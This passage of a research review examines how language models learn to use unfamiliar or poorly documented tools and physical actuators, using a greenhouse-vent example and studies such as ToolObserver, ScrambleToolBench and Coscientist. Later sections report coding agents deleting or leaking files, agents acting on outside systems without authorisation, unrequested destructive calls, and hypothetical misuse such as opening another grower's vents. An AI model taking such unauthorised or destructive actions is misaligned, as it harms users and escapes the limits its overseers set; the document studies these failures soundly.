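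The quality of the descriptions also matters, which helps explain why hiding the names had such uneven effects in *Live API-Bench*. In one of its three sets of tasks, each task needed a single call to a specific, well-described function. Models did only about 3 per cent worse there without the names, which is very hard to explain if models ignore descriptions. In the other two sets, which relied on general functions such as filtering and sorting, performance fell almost to zero, though the best models had completed only 15 and 17 per cent of those tasks even with the original names. *Live API-Bench* attributes the fall to vaguer descriptions, which meant the models could get some of the information they needed only from the names.

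Names can help models even when the names add no necessary information. In *When Names Disappear*, models had to predict a program's output from its code. The output doesn't in principle depend on the variable names, but hiding the names cut accuracy from 85.7 to 76.1 per cent on one set of programs and from 85.4 to 71.2 per cent on another.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, put this dependence to use. Small models often call tools that don't exist but have plausible names, apparently because those are the names they expect. The researchers' method, PA-Tool, changes the tools' names to suit the model. It gives the model a description of a tool and asks it for a name many times, with some randomness. It then gives each suggestion `s` a "peakedness" score, `φ(s)`, which is the number of other suggestions that closely resemble it:

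```
τ    = α × (number of characters in the longest suggestion)

φ(s) = number of other suggestions within edit distance τ of s
```

Edit distance is the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. Lee and colleagues set `α` to 0.2 and collected 32 suggestions per name, but this example uses only five. Suppose the grower's vent program has the unhelpful name `rv_ctl`, and the model suggests the names in the table. The longest, `control_airflow`, has 15 characters, so `τ = 0.2 × 15 = 3`.

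| Suggested name | Other suggestions within 3 edits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `set_vent` | `set_vents` (1 edit) | 1 |
| `set_vents` | `set_vent` (1 edit), `open_vents` (3 edits) | 2 |
| `open_vents` | `set_vents` (3 edits) | 1 |
| `set_roof_vent` | none | 0 |
| `control_airflow` | none | 0 |

PA-Tool picks `set_vents`, which has the highest score. The model sees that name from then on, and the application translates its calls back to `rv_ctl`. The vent program and the model's weights stay the same.

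Lee and colleagues tried this on four models with three to eight billion parameters. The largest gain was Llama3.2-3B's rise from 43.6 to 60.6 per cent on a test of recognising that no available tool is suitable. On another benchmark, the models' accuracy in choosing a tool rose by 5.7 to 10.5 percentage points. Calls to plausible but nonexistent tools fell by 80 per cent. But Qwen2.5-3B got slightly worse at choosing several tools for one task, falling from 75.1 to 72.6 per cent, and Llama3.1-8B's accuracy in identifying parameters rose by only one point.

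Familiar names seem to matter more here than the peakedness formula. On the test with the 17-point gain, Llama3.2-3B scored 65.7 per cent with the names it suggested most often, compared with 60.6 per cent with PA-Tool's. Names chosen by two human annotators often did about as well. Lee and colleagues interpret peakedness as a sign of pretraining, but they also found that it rises when a model trains on tool descriptions, so a high score could come from either stage.

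Larger models also have trouble with names, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict. Deja's study of the tok notation used two checking programs, one for tok and one for the familiar XML format. The XML program took the document in a parameter named `xml`, and at least 93 per cent of Beam's calls to it arrived without a document. The tok program used a parameter named `text`, and Beam's calls to it did not have this problem.

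Deja ran a small test to find the cause. Documents reached the tok checker in 9 of 9 calls but reached the XML checker in only 2 of 9. The contents made no difference, since plain text also failed to arrive when the parameter was named `xml`, and XML arrived when it was named `text`. When he renamed the XML checker's parameter to `text`, the document arrived in 3 of 3 calls. Removing the parameter's description but keeping the name `xml` did not fix the problem.

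The test is tiny, but the pattern is clear enough to identify the name as the trigger. The underlying fault could be in Beam's weights or in the software that converts its output into calls. Either way, Beam could write valid XML when it didn't have to pass the document through a tool, and training on over a thousand tools (if this is the same Beam) had not prevented the failure. If the grower's vent tool had a fault like this, Beam might understand the vents and the request and still fail to open them.

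### How well the explanations can be separated

We know more about the effect of tool names than about the effects of the two stages of training, because researchers can easily change a tool's name but not how a model was trained. Names clearly help, particularly with small models and vague descriptions. But they can't be the whole explanation, because models did only slightly worse without the original names on the well-described functions in *Live API-Bench*, and documentation helped a lot with the new library functions in *NovelAPIBench*.

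It is much harder to tell how much of the rest comes from pretraining and how much from tool training. Every tool-trained model in these studies was pretrained first, so none of them shows what tool training could achieve alone. Most plausibly, pretraining provides most of the knowledge needed to understand a tool's description, while tool training teaches models how to format calls and, less successfully, when to make them. The self-training in *Tool-R0* and the early success with renamed commands both support this view, but neither is conclusive because both sets of models had other training after pretraining.

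To separate the explanations, researchers would have to control a model's training from the start. They could pretrain two models of the same design on equal amounts of text, one on a broad collection and the other only on code and software manuals. Both would then get the same instruction tuning, without tool calls. Next, they would make three copies of each model. One would get no further training, one would practise on many different invented tools, and one would get the same amount of training on tasks without tools. The third copy is needed because Ma and colleagues found that much of the gain from tool training can come from practice on the questions themselves.

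All six models would then face new invented tools, some of which break a familiar convention. Each tool would appear with an informative, a meaningless or a misleading name, and either with or without its description. Models that have never seen a tool call need to know what one looks like, so every prompt could include a worked call to an unrelated tool. That keeps the test zero-shot for the tool in question. If `S` is the share of tasks in which the first call has the intended effect, four differences would matter most:

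```
use of descriptions  =  S(description) - S(no description)
                        with meaningless names

use of names         =  S(informative name) - S(meaningless name)
                        without descriptions

tool training        =  S(practised on tools) - S(practised on other tasks)
                        with descriptions and meaningless names

broad pretraining    =  S(broad text) - S(code and manuals only)
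                        with descriptions and meaningless names
```

A model that relies mainly on names would show a small first difference and a large second one, and a misleading name would often lead it to make the wrong call. If tool training helped the broadly pretrained model far more than the other, that would support the idea that tool training brings out knowledge the model already has. A large effect of tool training and almost no effect of broad pretraining would count most against the contrast premise. The tests should also include requests that need no tool, since extra calls caused much of the damage in Luo's experiments.

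Pretraining two models from scratch is expensive, so researchers would probably have to use small ones, which may depend on names more than large ones do. A cheaper version could start from an existing pretrained model and leave out the comparison between broad and narrow text. That would measure the effects of names, descriptions and tool training, but not the effect of the breadth of pretraining.

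## Tools with missing or misleading descriptions

The grower's vent program came with an accurate description. Suppose the grower had instead named it `rv_ctl`, described it as "Controls vents" and forgotten to list the parameters. A model couldn't learn from that text that it has to give a bay number, or that 50 means halfway. The operation premise covers this tool only if the model can work out the missing details by calling it.

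### The quality of published descriptions

Poor tool descriptions are common. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers for "smells", a programmers' word for signs of poor quality. According to a summary by MCP Playground Online, 97.1 per cent of the descriptions had at least one smell, and 56 per cent did not clearly state the tool's purpose. But fuller descriptions raised task success by a median of only 5.85 percentage points, which suggests that models can often cope with poor ones.

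The wording of a description also affects which tool a model picks. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) sorted the defects in tool descriptions on more than 10,000 servers into 18 kinds. When several servers offered the same function, models chose the one whose description met the study's standard in 72 per cent of cases, against a baseline of 20 per cent. But a good description doesn't guarantee a good tool, and Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a description drastically increase how often models choose the tool over its competitors.

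### Undocumented tools and tools that are hard to document

Hallinan and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a tool's description may be inadequate. "Documentation opacity" means that somebody could describe the tool's behaviour but hasn't. "Intrinsic opacity" means that the behaviour is too complex to describe fully. A search engine is easy to call, but even its creators can't predict how it will rank the results of every query. The vent has some of both problems. The grower could explain the scale in one sentence, but couldn't say how much a half-open vent will cool the bay on a given afternoon.

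*When Tool Documentation Falls Short*, a paper from Samaya AI, which builds AI agents for finance, gives the example of a market data tool that seems to supply live prices but returns them an hour late. One more sentence of documentation would fix that. A search tool that silently leaves out relevant passages is harder to document, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will miss.

The benchmark OpaqueToolsBench has three parts: simple functions with most of their documentation removed, chess engines with hidden strengths, and search tools that each cover different documents.

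### Learning a function by calling it

The first part has 150 requests, such as fetching the weather or computing the area of a polygon, with about three functions available for each. Hallinan and colleagues gave the functions meaningless names like `function_1` and removed different amounts of the documentation in different versions.

When GPT-5 had the real descriptions but not the parameters, it scored 0 because it kept calling the functions without arguments. A description that omits the parameters looks just like the description of a function that has none, so these descriptions were misleading as well as incomplete.

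The researchers' remedy, ToolObserver, improves the descriptions in a loop:

1. The model attempts the request using the current descriptions, and the software records each call, result and error message.
2. An editor, also GPT-5 in the main tests, reads the record. It rewrites the description of any function that the model called and that seems badly described.
3. The model tries the request again with the new descriptions.
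4. The loop ends when the editor makes no more changes, or after ten rounds. The model then attempts the request with the final descriptions, and only that attempt counts.

The editor never sees the correct answer in this part of the benchmark. For the vent tool, a round might go like this:

```
description:  Set how far the roof vents of one bay are open.
call:         function_1()
result:       error: missing arguments 'bay' and 'percent_open'

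rewritten:    Set how far the roof vents of one bay are open.
              Requires two numbers, bay and percent_open.
call:         function_1(bay=3, percent_open=50)
```

Python functions often produce such errors, which probably made missing parameters easy to recover. After an average of 2.66 rounds, GPT-5 scored 0.86, compared with 0.95 when it had perfect documentation. When it started with only the meaningless names, it averaged 3.44 rounds and scored 0.80. It scored lower, 0.64, on tasks with several functions to choose from.

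The instructions required the model to make at least one tool call for every request and told it to guess if it was unsure what a tool did. This matters if we want to apply the result to actuators. A wrong guess about a weather lookup does almost no harm, but the same instructions would have a model open vents to find out what a tool does.

### Chess engines and search tools

In the chess test, GPT-5 had four tools that each suggested a move. One played at master strength in the opening and made random legal moves for the rest of the game. The other three did the same for the middlegame, endgame and late endgame. All four looked identical to GPT-5. Another version had three tools that differed only in playing strength.

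In the chess test, the model instead explored by playing stretches of ten moves from 200 training positions, and a strong chess program helped the editor by scoring the position at the end of each. The editor studied these games in batches of ten, merged its conclusions, and kept the patterns that recurred across batches. The search test also had a training set, and the editor could see the correct answers for it.

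The table shows GPT-5's results on all three parts of the benchmark. For chess, the figures show how often it chose the best engine, and for the other parts they show its accuracy. The last column is

```
share of gap closed = (after exploration - limited descriptions)
                      / (full descriptions - limited descriptions)
```

| Tools | Limited descriptions (%) | After exploration (%) | Full descriptions (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
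|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions without parameters | 0 | 86 | 95 | 91 |
| Chess engines for different phases | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 41 |
| Chess engines of different strengths | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 | 6 |
| Nine specialised search tools | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 86 |
| The same nine and a general search tool | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 | 5 |

Exploration closed most of the gap for simple functions, but the other results are uneven. Hallinan and colleagues describe the gain in the last row as a significant portion of the gap, but it is 0.3 points on 747 questions, or about two questions.

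Even with full descriptions, GPT-5 chose the right engine for the phase only 64.4 per cent of the time. Hallinan and colleagues don't explain why, but the descriptions themselves suggest a reason. They define each phase by the number of pieces left, excluding kings: 26 or more for the opening, 14 to 25 for the middlegame, and so on. The tools take the board as a line of text, like this one:

```
r1bq1rk1/ppp2ppp/2n2n2/8/8/2N2N2/PPP2PPP/R1BQ1RK1
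```

Each letter is a piece, and each digit is a number of empty squares. The line has 26 letters, but two are kings, which don't count, so the total is 24 and the position belongs to the middlegame engine. Including the kings would make it look like an opening. GPT-5 had to get this count right on every move, and the researchers set its reasoning effort to the minimum for at least some of the chess runs.

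The results for engines that differed only in strength support this explanation. The full descriptions included each engine's rating, so GPT-5 didn't have to analyse the board, and it chose the strongest engine every time. GPT-5 could therefore act on a description, but a description that states exactly when to use a tool doesn't help much if the model can't tell whether those conditions hold.

Two sentences are enough to describe each of these engines completely, so the difficulty is in discovering how they behave. Exploration also led to some false conclusions. ToolObserver's final description of the opening engine recommends it for simplified positions, "especially endgames", where it moves at random. ToolObserver's descriptions also credit the weakest of the three rated engines with decisive play and never mention that the strongest one is stronger. Any engine will look good in some positions,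 and the editor seems to have mistaken chance results for real patterns.

### Testing each tool separately, or not at all

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLAY2PROMPT*, explore each tool separately before the model has a real task. Their method makes trial calls until some succeed, then writes a question that each successful call would answer. It favours questions that the model gets wrong with the original documentation, and rewrites the documentation until the model does better on them. They tested this on a set of functions after removing half of the parameter descriptions. GPT-3.5's average accuracy rose from 77.8 to 87.3 per cent, and the newer GPT-4o's rose from 88.7 to 91.6 per cent.

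Play2Prompt did worse on OpaqueToolsBench, although ToolObserver's own creators ran that comparison. On the functions with only meaningless names, it scored 0.44 and ToolObserver scored 0.80. Play2Prompt's exploration also used about 7.5 times as many tokens. For the four phase engines, it wrote careful notes on chess notation but nothing about when each engine plays well. A single call to any of the engines returns a legal move in the right notation, so separate tests reveal a tool's format much better than its value for a task.

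Trial calls may also be unsafe, or impossible if the tool isn't running yet. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Trace-Free+ to rewrite descriptions without calling the tool. They began with examples that included summaries of successful and failed calls, then gradually switched to examples without the summaries, so the model had to learn what usually goes wrong with tools of a given kind.

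One example is a service that rates how walkable a place is. Its published description was just "Get Walk Score", and the explanation of its `format` parameter came from an unrelated movie service. From the parameter list, Trace-Free+ inferred that latitude must lie between -90 and 90, and that `format` must be "json" or empty.

On requests that needed several steps, the rewritten descriptions raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 33.5 to 44.6 per cent. But with descriptions from a model that was simply prompted with general guidelines for good documentation, the rate was 41.5 per cent, so most of the gain didn't require the special training. The test called the correct tool at each step even if GPT-4.1 had chosen another, so a mistake in one step didn't affect the next.

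Trace-Free+ can fill in gaps only because most tools follow conventions. If a vent controller used 0 to mean open and nothing explained this, the model would probably write that 0 means closed, leaving the grower with a description that is clear and complete but false.

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model the same information about its tools either as ordinary prose or as a strict JSON schema. This was a weak pilot study, with one very small model that completed none of the tasks in any condition. With a schema, the average number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but the number of valid calls that did nothing useful rose from 0.93 to 3.03. More detailed error messages made no difference to either figure.

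That could be worse for an actuator, because its software can reject invalid calls but will usually carry out valid ones.

### Tools that change after the model has learned them

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave models 28 tools for a simulated computer system and removed almost every clue to what the tools did. The tools had random names and hidden parameters, and their results used random labels, even for success and failure. If a model called a tool with the wrong parameters, however, the error message listed the right ones. The model could take up to 100 actions on each of the five tasks in a run, and it could reuse what it had learned from earlier tasks in that run.

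The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model completed all five tasks. In the third column of results, a quarter of the tool names changed places between tasks. The last column adds random failures and time limits.

| Model | Normal tools | Scrambled tools | Names reassigned | All difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 20 |
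| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 15 models | 93 | 32 | 23 | 3 |

Three of the models completed every basic run without descriptions, but they took 81 to 116 actions per run instead of about 25. GPT-5.4 failed in 90 per cent of the runs, always because it ended the run early. It learned unfamiliar programming languages extremely well in Sharma's tests, so it may have failed here more from a lack of persistence than a lack of ability.

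When names change places, the model can find a missing tool quite cheaply. Suppose `fn_a` used to read files but now lists folders. The model should next call the name that used to list folders, see what that does now, and continue in the same way. The seven reassigned names formed a ring, so this takes at most six extra calls. Allowing for the chance that a task needs none of the moved tools, Toh and colleagues calculate the average cost as

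```
(1 - C(21,4) / C(28,4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls per reassignment
```

where `C(21,4)` is the number of ways to choose a task's four tools from the 21 that did not move, and `C(28,4)` the number of ways to choose them from all 28.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 72 extra actions over four reassignments, or 18 each. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because the shortcut requires a complete map of the tools, and Gemini had successfully used only about 21 of the 28 by the end of the first task. But neither Gemini nor Claude Sonnet 5 consistently found the shortcut. Models also kept calling tools by their old names, which Toh and colleagues call "belief inertia". Sonnet 5 did this 2.33 times per task, although it still completed every run.

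### False descriptions

A false description may give the model no sign that anything is missing. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) defines the problem as a mismatch between what a tool's description conveys and what its code does, including effects the description omits. One example is a tool that is described as searching local and cloud files but searches only local ones. If the file a user wants is in the cloud, the tool finds nothing and reports no error, so the model may well tell the user that the file doesn't exist.

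The model never sees the tool's code, so it can detect a possible error in the description only if the text conflicts with what the model has learned or, after a call, with the tool's results.

It is hard to predict whether a model will rely on a tool's description, the tool's results, or what the model learned earlier. The small model that Lv and colleagues trained often followed an old order of calls even though the documentation gave a new one. Trace-Free+ also relied on its expectations over the text about movies, in that case correctly. With reassigned tools, the best models eventually followed the results over what they had learned earlier, but only after some wasted calls.

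ToolObserver revises tool descriptions using the results of calls, but its test of accuracy is fairly shallow. Under the editor's instructions, a description counts as accurate if calls succeed and produce the expected output. This test would catch a missing bay number, but not prices that are an hour old or a side effect that never appears in the output.

None of these studies gave a capable model a false description of an actuator and measured how soon the model stopped relying on it. The vent with a reversed scale shows how hard a false description could be to detect. Suppose the description gives the usual scale, and the model sends 100 to open the vents. The controller closes them and returns "Bay 3 vents at 100%". This message matches the description and the model's expectations, though all three are wrong. The only contrary evidence is the thermometer reading some minutes later, and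 a hot greenhouse has many other possible explanations.

### Whether learning by trial counts

Once a model's context contains one of its own successful calls, that call serves as a demonstration, so later calls aren't zero-shot. But the model's weights haven't changed, and its developers didn't need to know the tool existed. Learning by trial therefore still supports the claim that a new actuator can widen what a broad model brings about, whatever its developers trained it on, though it gives less support to the claim that this happens immediately.

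The delay was two or three rounds for simple functions and much longer for the scrambled tools. What the model learns also disappears with the context unless it is saved. ToolObserver saves it as a new description, which the next model can use from the start. When Toh and colleagues let some models keep notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate under all difficulties rose from 20 to 50 per cent. But notes can go out of date. When names were reassigned, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names slightly more often with notes than without them.

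A more serious limit is that trying an actuator has physical effects. The tools in *ScrambleToolBench* only return information, so a model could try them all without changing anything. A grower might let a model experiment with the vents on a calm day, but not with a pump that doses fertiliser, because one wrong guess about the units could kill the crop. Learning by trial extends the operation premise to badly described tools if mistakes do little harm and the results show what the tool did. If the first call has to be right, the model still needs an accurate description.

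## What a new tool lets a model bring about

A model that sends `percent_open: 50` to bay 3 has made a correct call, but the grower wants healthy tomatoes. The consequence premise is that pretraining has taught the model enough about the world to pick calls that serve such a purpose.

One way to put the argument's conclusion is that a broad model can "exploit" actuators nobody trained it on. That word can mean quite different things:

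- Productive use: the model uses the tool for the job its provider had in mind, such as cooling the tomatoes.
- Repurposing: the model uses the tool for some other end. This may be harmless, like opening the vents to let a trapped bird out, or harmful, like opening them on a freezing night to kill the crop.
- Attacking a flaw: the model gets the tool to do something it should have refused. If several growers share a greenhouse and the controller never checks who rents which bay, a model working for one of them could open another's vents.

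Most of the evidence concerns models using tools for their intended purpose. Even when gpt-3.5-turbo combined new vision tools into an image editor, each tool did the job its developers had built it for. Using a tool for a different purpose takes much the same knowledge of its effects. Exploiting a flaw in a tool also takes knowledge of how software fails, which a provider is unlikely to include in the tool's description.

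### What the vent description leaves out

The description of `set_vent` covers only the bay number, the scale and what the call returns. It doesn't mention plants or weather. To use the vents well or badly on purpose, a model also needs facts like these:

| What the model must already know | Saving the crop | Ruining the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Hot air rises and escapes through an open roof. | Open the vents on a hot afternoon. | Keep them shut. |
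| Frost kills tomato plants. | Close the vents before a freezing night. | Open them fully at midnight. |
| Strong wind can break an open vent. | Close the vents before a storm. | Open them as the wind picks up. |
| Mould spreads in still, damp air. | Open the vents a little in wet weather. | Keep them shut for a week. |

A model with enough information to protect the tomatoes could use the same facts equally well to kill the plants.

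The right vent setting can change while the description stays the same, so the description can't contain this knowledge. The vents should be open when the tomatoes are at 34 °C and the air outside is mild, and shut on a frosty night. The thermometer can show which case applies, but its reading doesn't include the fact that frost kills tomatoes.

A standard formula from decision theory separates the parts. The best setting `a` is the one with the highest value of

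```
Σ P(s' | s, a) × V(s')
```

where `s` is the present situation, `s'` is a situation that might follow, `P(s' | s, a)` is the probability that it will follow if the model chooses `a`, and `V(s')` is how good it would be. The sum covers every situation that might follow. The tool description supplies the possible settings. The request and earlier results supply most of `s` and `V`. Only knowledge of the world can supply `P`. Reversing the sign of `V` turns saving the crop into ruining it, but leaves `P` as it was. A language model probably doesn't calculate any such sum, but it needs the same information to choose well.

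Text about frost, mould and greenhouses is common, so any broadly pretrained model has almost certainly seen these facts. The model is less certain to use them at the right moment, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

### A heater-shaker newer than the model

In an early experiment with real equipment, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) built a chemistry system called Coscientist around GPT-4, described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. The model had four commands for searching the web, running Python code, looking up documentation and carrying out an experiment. The equipment was a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between the wells of a plate, and a module that heats and shakes the plate. The module came out after OpenAI had finished collecting GPT-4's training data.

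Boiko and colleagues asked GPT-4 to carry out two standard reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, and supplied a plate of chemicals that included ingredients for both. GPT-4 looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot. The program used the wrong method name for the heater-shaker, so GPT-4 searched the robot's documentation and corrected the program, which then ran successfully. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

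Models also depended on documentation for exact names when they used the new library functions in *NovelAPIBench*. A heater-shaker's manual doesn't explain which ingredients belong in which reaction, so GPT-4 had to get the chemistry from somewhere else. It handled the chemistry well. For example, it never chose phenylboronic acid, which the Suzuki coupling needs, for the Sonogashira coupling.

Pretraining doesn't fully explain this, since GPT-4 could also read about the reactions online. In a separate test of planning how to make seven common compounds, GPT-4 with web search gave an acceptable answer for ibuprofen, while every model without web access got it wrong. So one tool can provide some of the knowledge a model needs to use another, which makes the consequence premise a little easier to satisfy than its wording suggests.

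GPT-4 also failed to use facts it had surely read. In one puzzle, it had to work out which of three wells held red, yellow and blue liquid by measuring how they absorbed light. It solved the puzzle only after it was prompted to think about how different colours absorb light.

A more direct test of its predictions used published tables of reaction yields. GPT-4 chose the conditions for a reaction, received the yield from the table and chose again, up to 20 times. Boiko and colleagues scored each choice as

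```
normalised advantage = (yield - average yield) / (best yield - average yield)
```

so choosing at random would score about 0, and the best conditions score 1. The score for the first choice depends entirely on what the model already knows. Some of GPT-4's first choices were poor, but its scores rose as results came in. By the best yield found so far, it also did better than a standard Bayesian optimiser, a statistical method for this kind of search. GPT-4 may have seen the tables in training, although Boiko and colleagues think its first choices would then have been better.

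A program can run successfully even when the experiment goes wrong. At a remote laboratory, GPT-4's code for analysing a caffeine sample ran successfully, but the measurements showed that the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the sample.

These demonstrations are evidence of productive use. They suggest that the model gets the form of a call from the documentation and the reason for making it from its broader knowledge. But GPT-4 is long obsolete, and we can't tell from a handful of demonstrations how often this would work.

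### Newer models and physical devices

In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to program an off-the-shelf robot dog to fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Only one team could use Claude. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, couldn't do the job alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human programmers. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 connected to the camera and the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), then wrote one program to control the robot and another to detect the ball.

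| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that both human teams finished |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

But the robot failed to fetch the ball. It got behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, with too little control to bring it back. People who steered the robot by hand could fetch the ball after some practice, because they saw it drift and corrected the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also programmed the robot to fetch it, so the hardware was capable of the task.

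Ilie and colleagues say the improvement came from general progress, not from a concerted effort on robotics. If so, this is good evidence that a model can productively use a physical device its developers didn't prepare it for. It is weaker evidence about new tools, because the robot is a commercial product and Claude may have read about it or similar ones in training. Anthropic was also testing its own model, and ran only three trials of each task.

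*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes control software that researchers are testing at the Advanced Light Source, a California laboratory that produces intense X-rays. The software generates a model's tool definitions while it runs, from the same information that its screens use. When staff install a new control panel, the model can use it without anyone writing a separate description. Every motor, detector and shutter offers the same basic commands, such as setting a value and reading one.

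This makes the interface premise almost trivial, but the model has to know more itself. A definition generated from software contains things like the names, types and default values of parameters, but it is unlikely to explain that moving a stage too far will crash a sample into a detector. Pandolfi and colleagues partly address this by letting staff restrict an add-on to one experimental station, so that the model at another doesn't automatically gain abilities that would be unsafe there.

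### Tools that reach other tools

The breadth of a tool matters as much as its novelty. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews several ways to connect language models to laboratory instruments. One model runs a machine that deposits very thin films, and can use only a small, fixed set of operations. Another controls an atomic force microscope by writing Python programs that the system runs directly, so it can also write long sequences of operations that nobody planned.

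Code execution, a command line and a web browser are general-purpose tools. The broadest tool of this kind is usually called computer use. The model receives screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, so it can operate almost any program a person could.

Suppose the grower gives a model a web browser to check the forecast. The browser is also logged in to the grower's email, a fertiliser supplier and a web page that controls the vents. The browser's description mentions none of these, but the model can send messages, order fertiliser and open the vents. The grower would have had to add each of these actions separately with single-purpose tools, whereas the browser extends the model's action space to everything the grower's accounts allow. That space grows whenever the grower signs up for another service.

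A single general-purpose tool, the command line, let Opus 4.7 use the robot dog's camera, lidar and legs. The model didn't need a separate tool description for each, because it could find out how they worked and write its own code.

A command line also gives a model access to things the user would rather it left alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, some from real incidents and others from deliberate attacks. Agents overwrote or otherwise altered files in 44 per cent of the reports, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17 per cent. In 42 per cent, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, which shows that an agent with access to a whole computer is hard to confine to one job. The reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because people don't report the commands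 that work.

General-purpose tools also give a model access to far more software that may have flaws. In 2026, developers including Anthropic reported that their agents had acted on outside systems in ways they weren't authorised to. This goes further than productive use, and some cases may have involved exploiting flaws.

### Whether models foresee side effects

A model may correctly identify what a tool is for and still fail to predict a call's other effects. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated company, using real business software with more than 4,000 built-in rules and 55 automatic workflows. Under one workflow, an employee who holds more than three pieces of equipment loses a level of security clearance. Under another, employees lose any equipment that requires a higher clearance than they have. A model that assigns someone a fourth laptop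 can therefore cause them to lose a different one, while the tool reports only that the assignment succeeded.

In 67 of the tasks, models had to predict every change that a series of calls would make to the company's database. Gupta and colleagues scored each prediction by its overlap with what happened:

```
score = (changes correctly predicted) / (all changes predicted or made)
```

The models, which included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 30 per cent. They usually predicted too few changes, which is perhaps unsurprising, because one routine update to a record can cause many. An example from Gupta and colleagues lists 88 changes in four tables.

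The scoring also counted a predicted change only if the table, the column and both the old and new values were exactly right. Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5 per cent of errors to confusion between readable names and internal identifiers. For example, a model could correctly predict which person would lose which laptop and still be marked wrong for writing the person's name instead of their identifier.

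In another 50 tasks, models had to reach a goal without breaking the company's rules. They received ordinary tool responses in both conditions, and in one they also received a log of every change each call had made.

| Model | Ordinary responses: goal reached (%) | Ordinary responses: goal reached, no rule broken (%) | Change log: goal reached (%) | Change log: goal reached, no rule broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
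| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

With ordinary responses, GPT-5.1 reached the goal without breaking a rule in only one of the 50 tasks. The logs helped every model, so missing information explains part of the failure. Even with the logs, the best model broke a rule or missed the goal in 70 per cent of the tasks.

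Gupta and colleagues conclude that models are blind to the dynamics of such systems. That seems a little harsh, because the workflows were hidden and a new employee wouldn't have guessed them either. A model can learn from pretraining that an open vent lets heat out, but not that this grower has wired the boiler to start whenever bay 3 drops below 18 °C, which means airing the bay on a cool morning burns gas for hours.

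Models seem to predict much better when the software is public. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) examined the reasoning a model wrote while working on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model's explicit predictions of what would happen next were right 69.9 per cent of the time, and 78.3 per cent after further training in predicting how environments respond. In one task, the model with this training correctly predicted that changing the routing settings of Postfix, a common mail program, would not be enough, because Postfix rejects unknown recipients before it checks routing. The version without this training got the order wrong and ran out of time.

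These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the simulated company, because they cover only the steps at which the model made an explicit prediction and were scored differently. But the contrast is what we would expect if pretraining teaches general knowledge but not local arrangements. The gain from further training also shows that pretraining hadn't taught the model all it could learn about effects.

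One possible remedy is to state a tool's effects in its description. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) did this for 128 simulated functions, using standard MCP labels that mark a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. "Destructive" covered anything that deletes data, moves money, reaches other people or acts on the physical world. The study tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and seven open models with at most eight billion parameters. The labels did not measurably change any model's success. Destructive calls that the user hadn't asked for became less common in three models and more common in five.

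The models weren't told to act on the labels, so they may have understood the effects and gone ahead anyway. The same problem affects another test, in which a scripted user could answer if a model asked before a destructive call. Only 53 of Haiku's 1,402 destructive calls came after the user had said yes, but the user had already requested most of those actions, so a model could reasonably have seen no need to ask.

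Kovalenko and Redchych also found that models sometimes repurposed tools clumsily. When they removed a function that a task needed, models often called a destructive one instead. One model with three billion parameters made 129 unrequested destructive calls in 200 such conversations. It used tools for purposes their provider hadn't intended, but with no benefit.

Training can make small models more careful, though mainly with tools they have practised on. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained models to ask for confirmation before destructive calls. Models trained without effect labels tied this habit to the names of particular tools and lost much of it with new tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only slightly. This suggests that the models hadn't understood why deleting a meeting calls for care, since they should then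 have taken the same care over cancelling an order.

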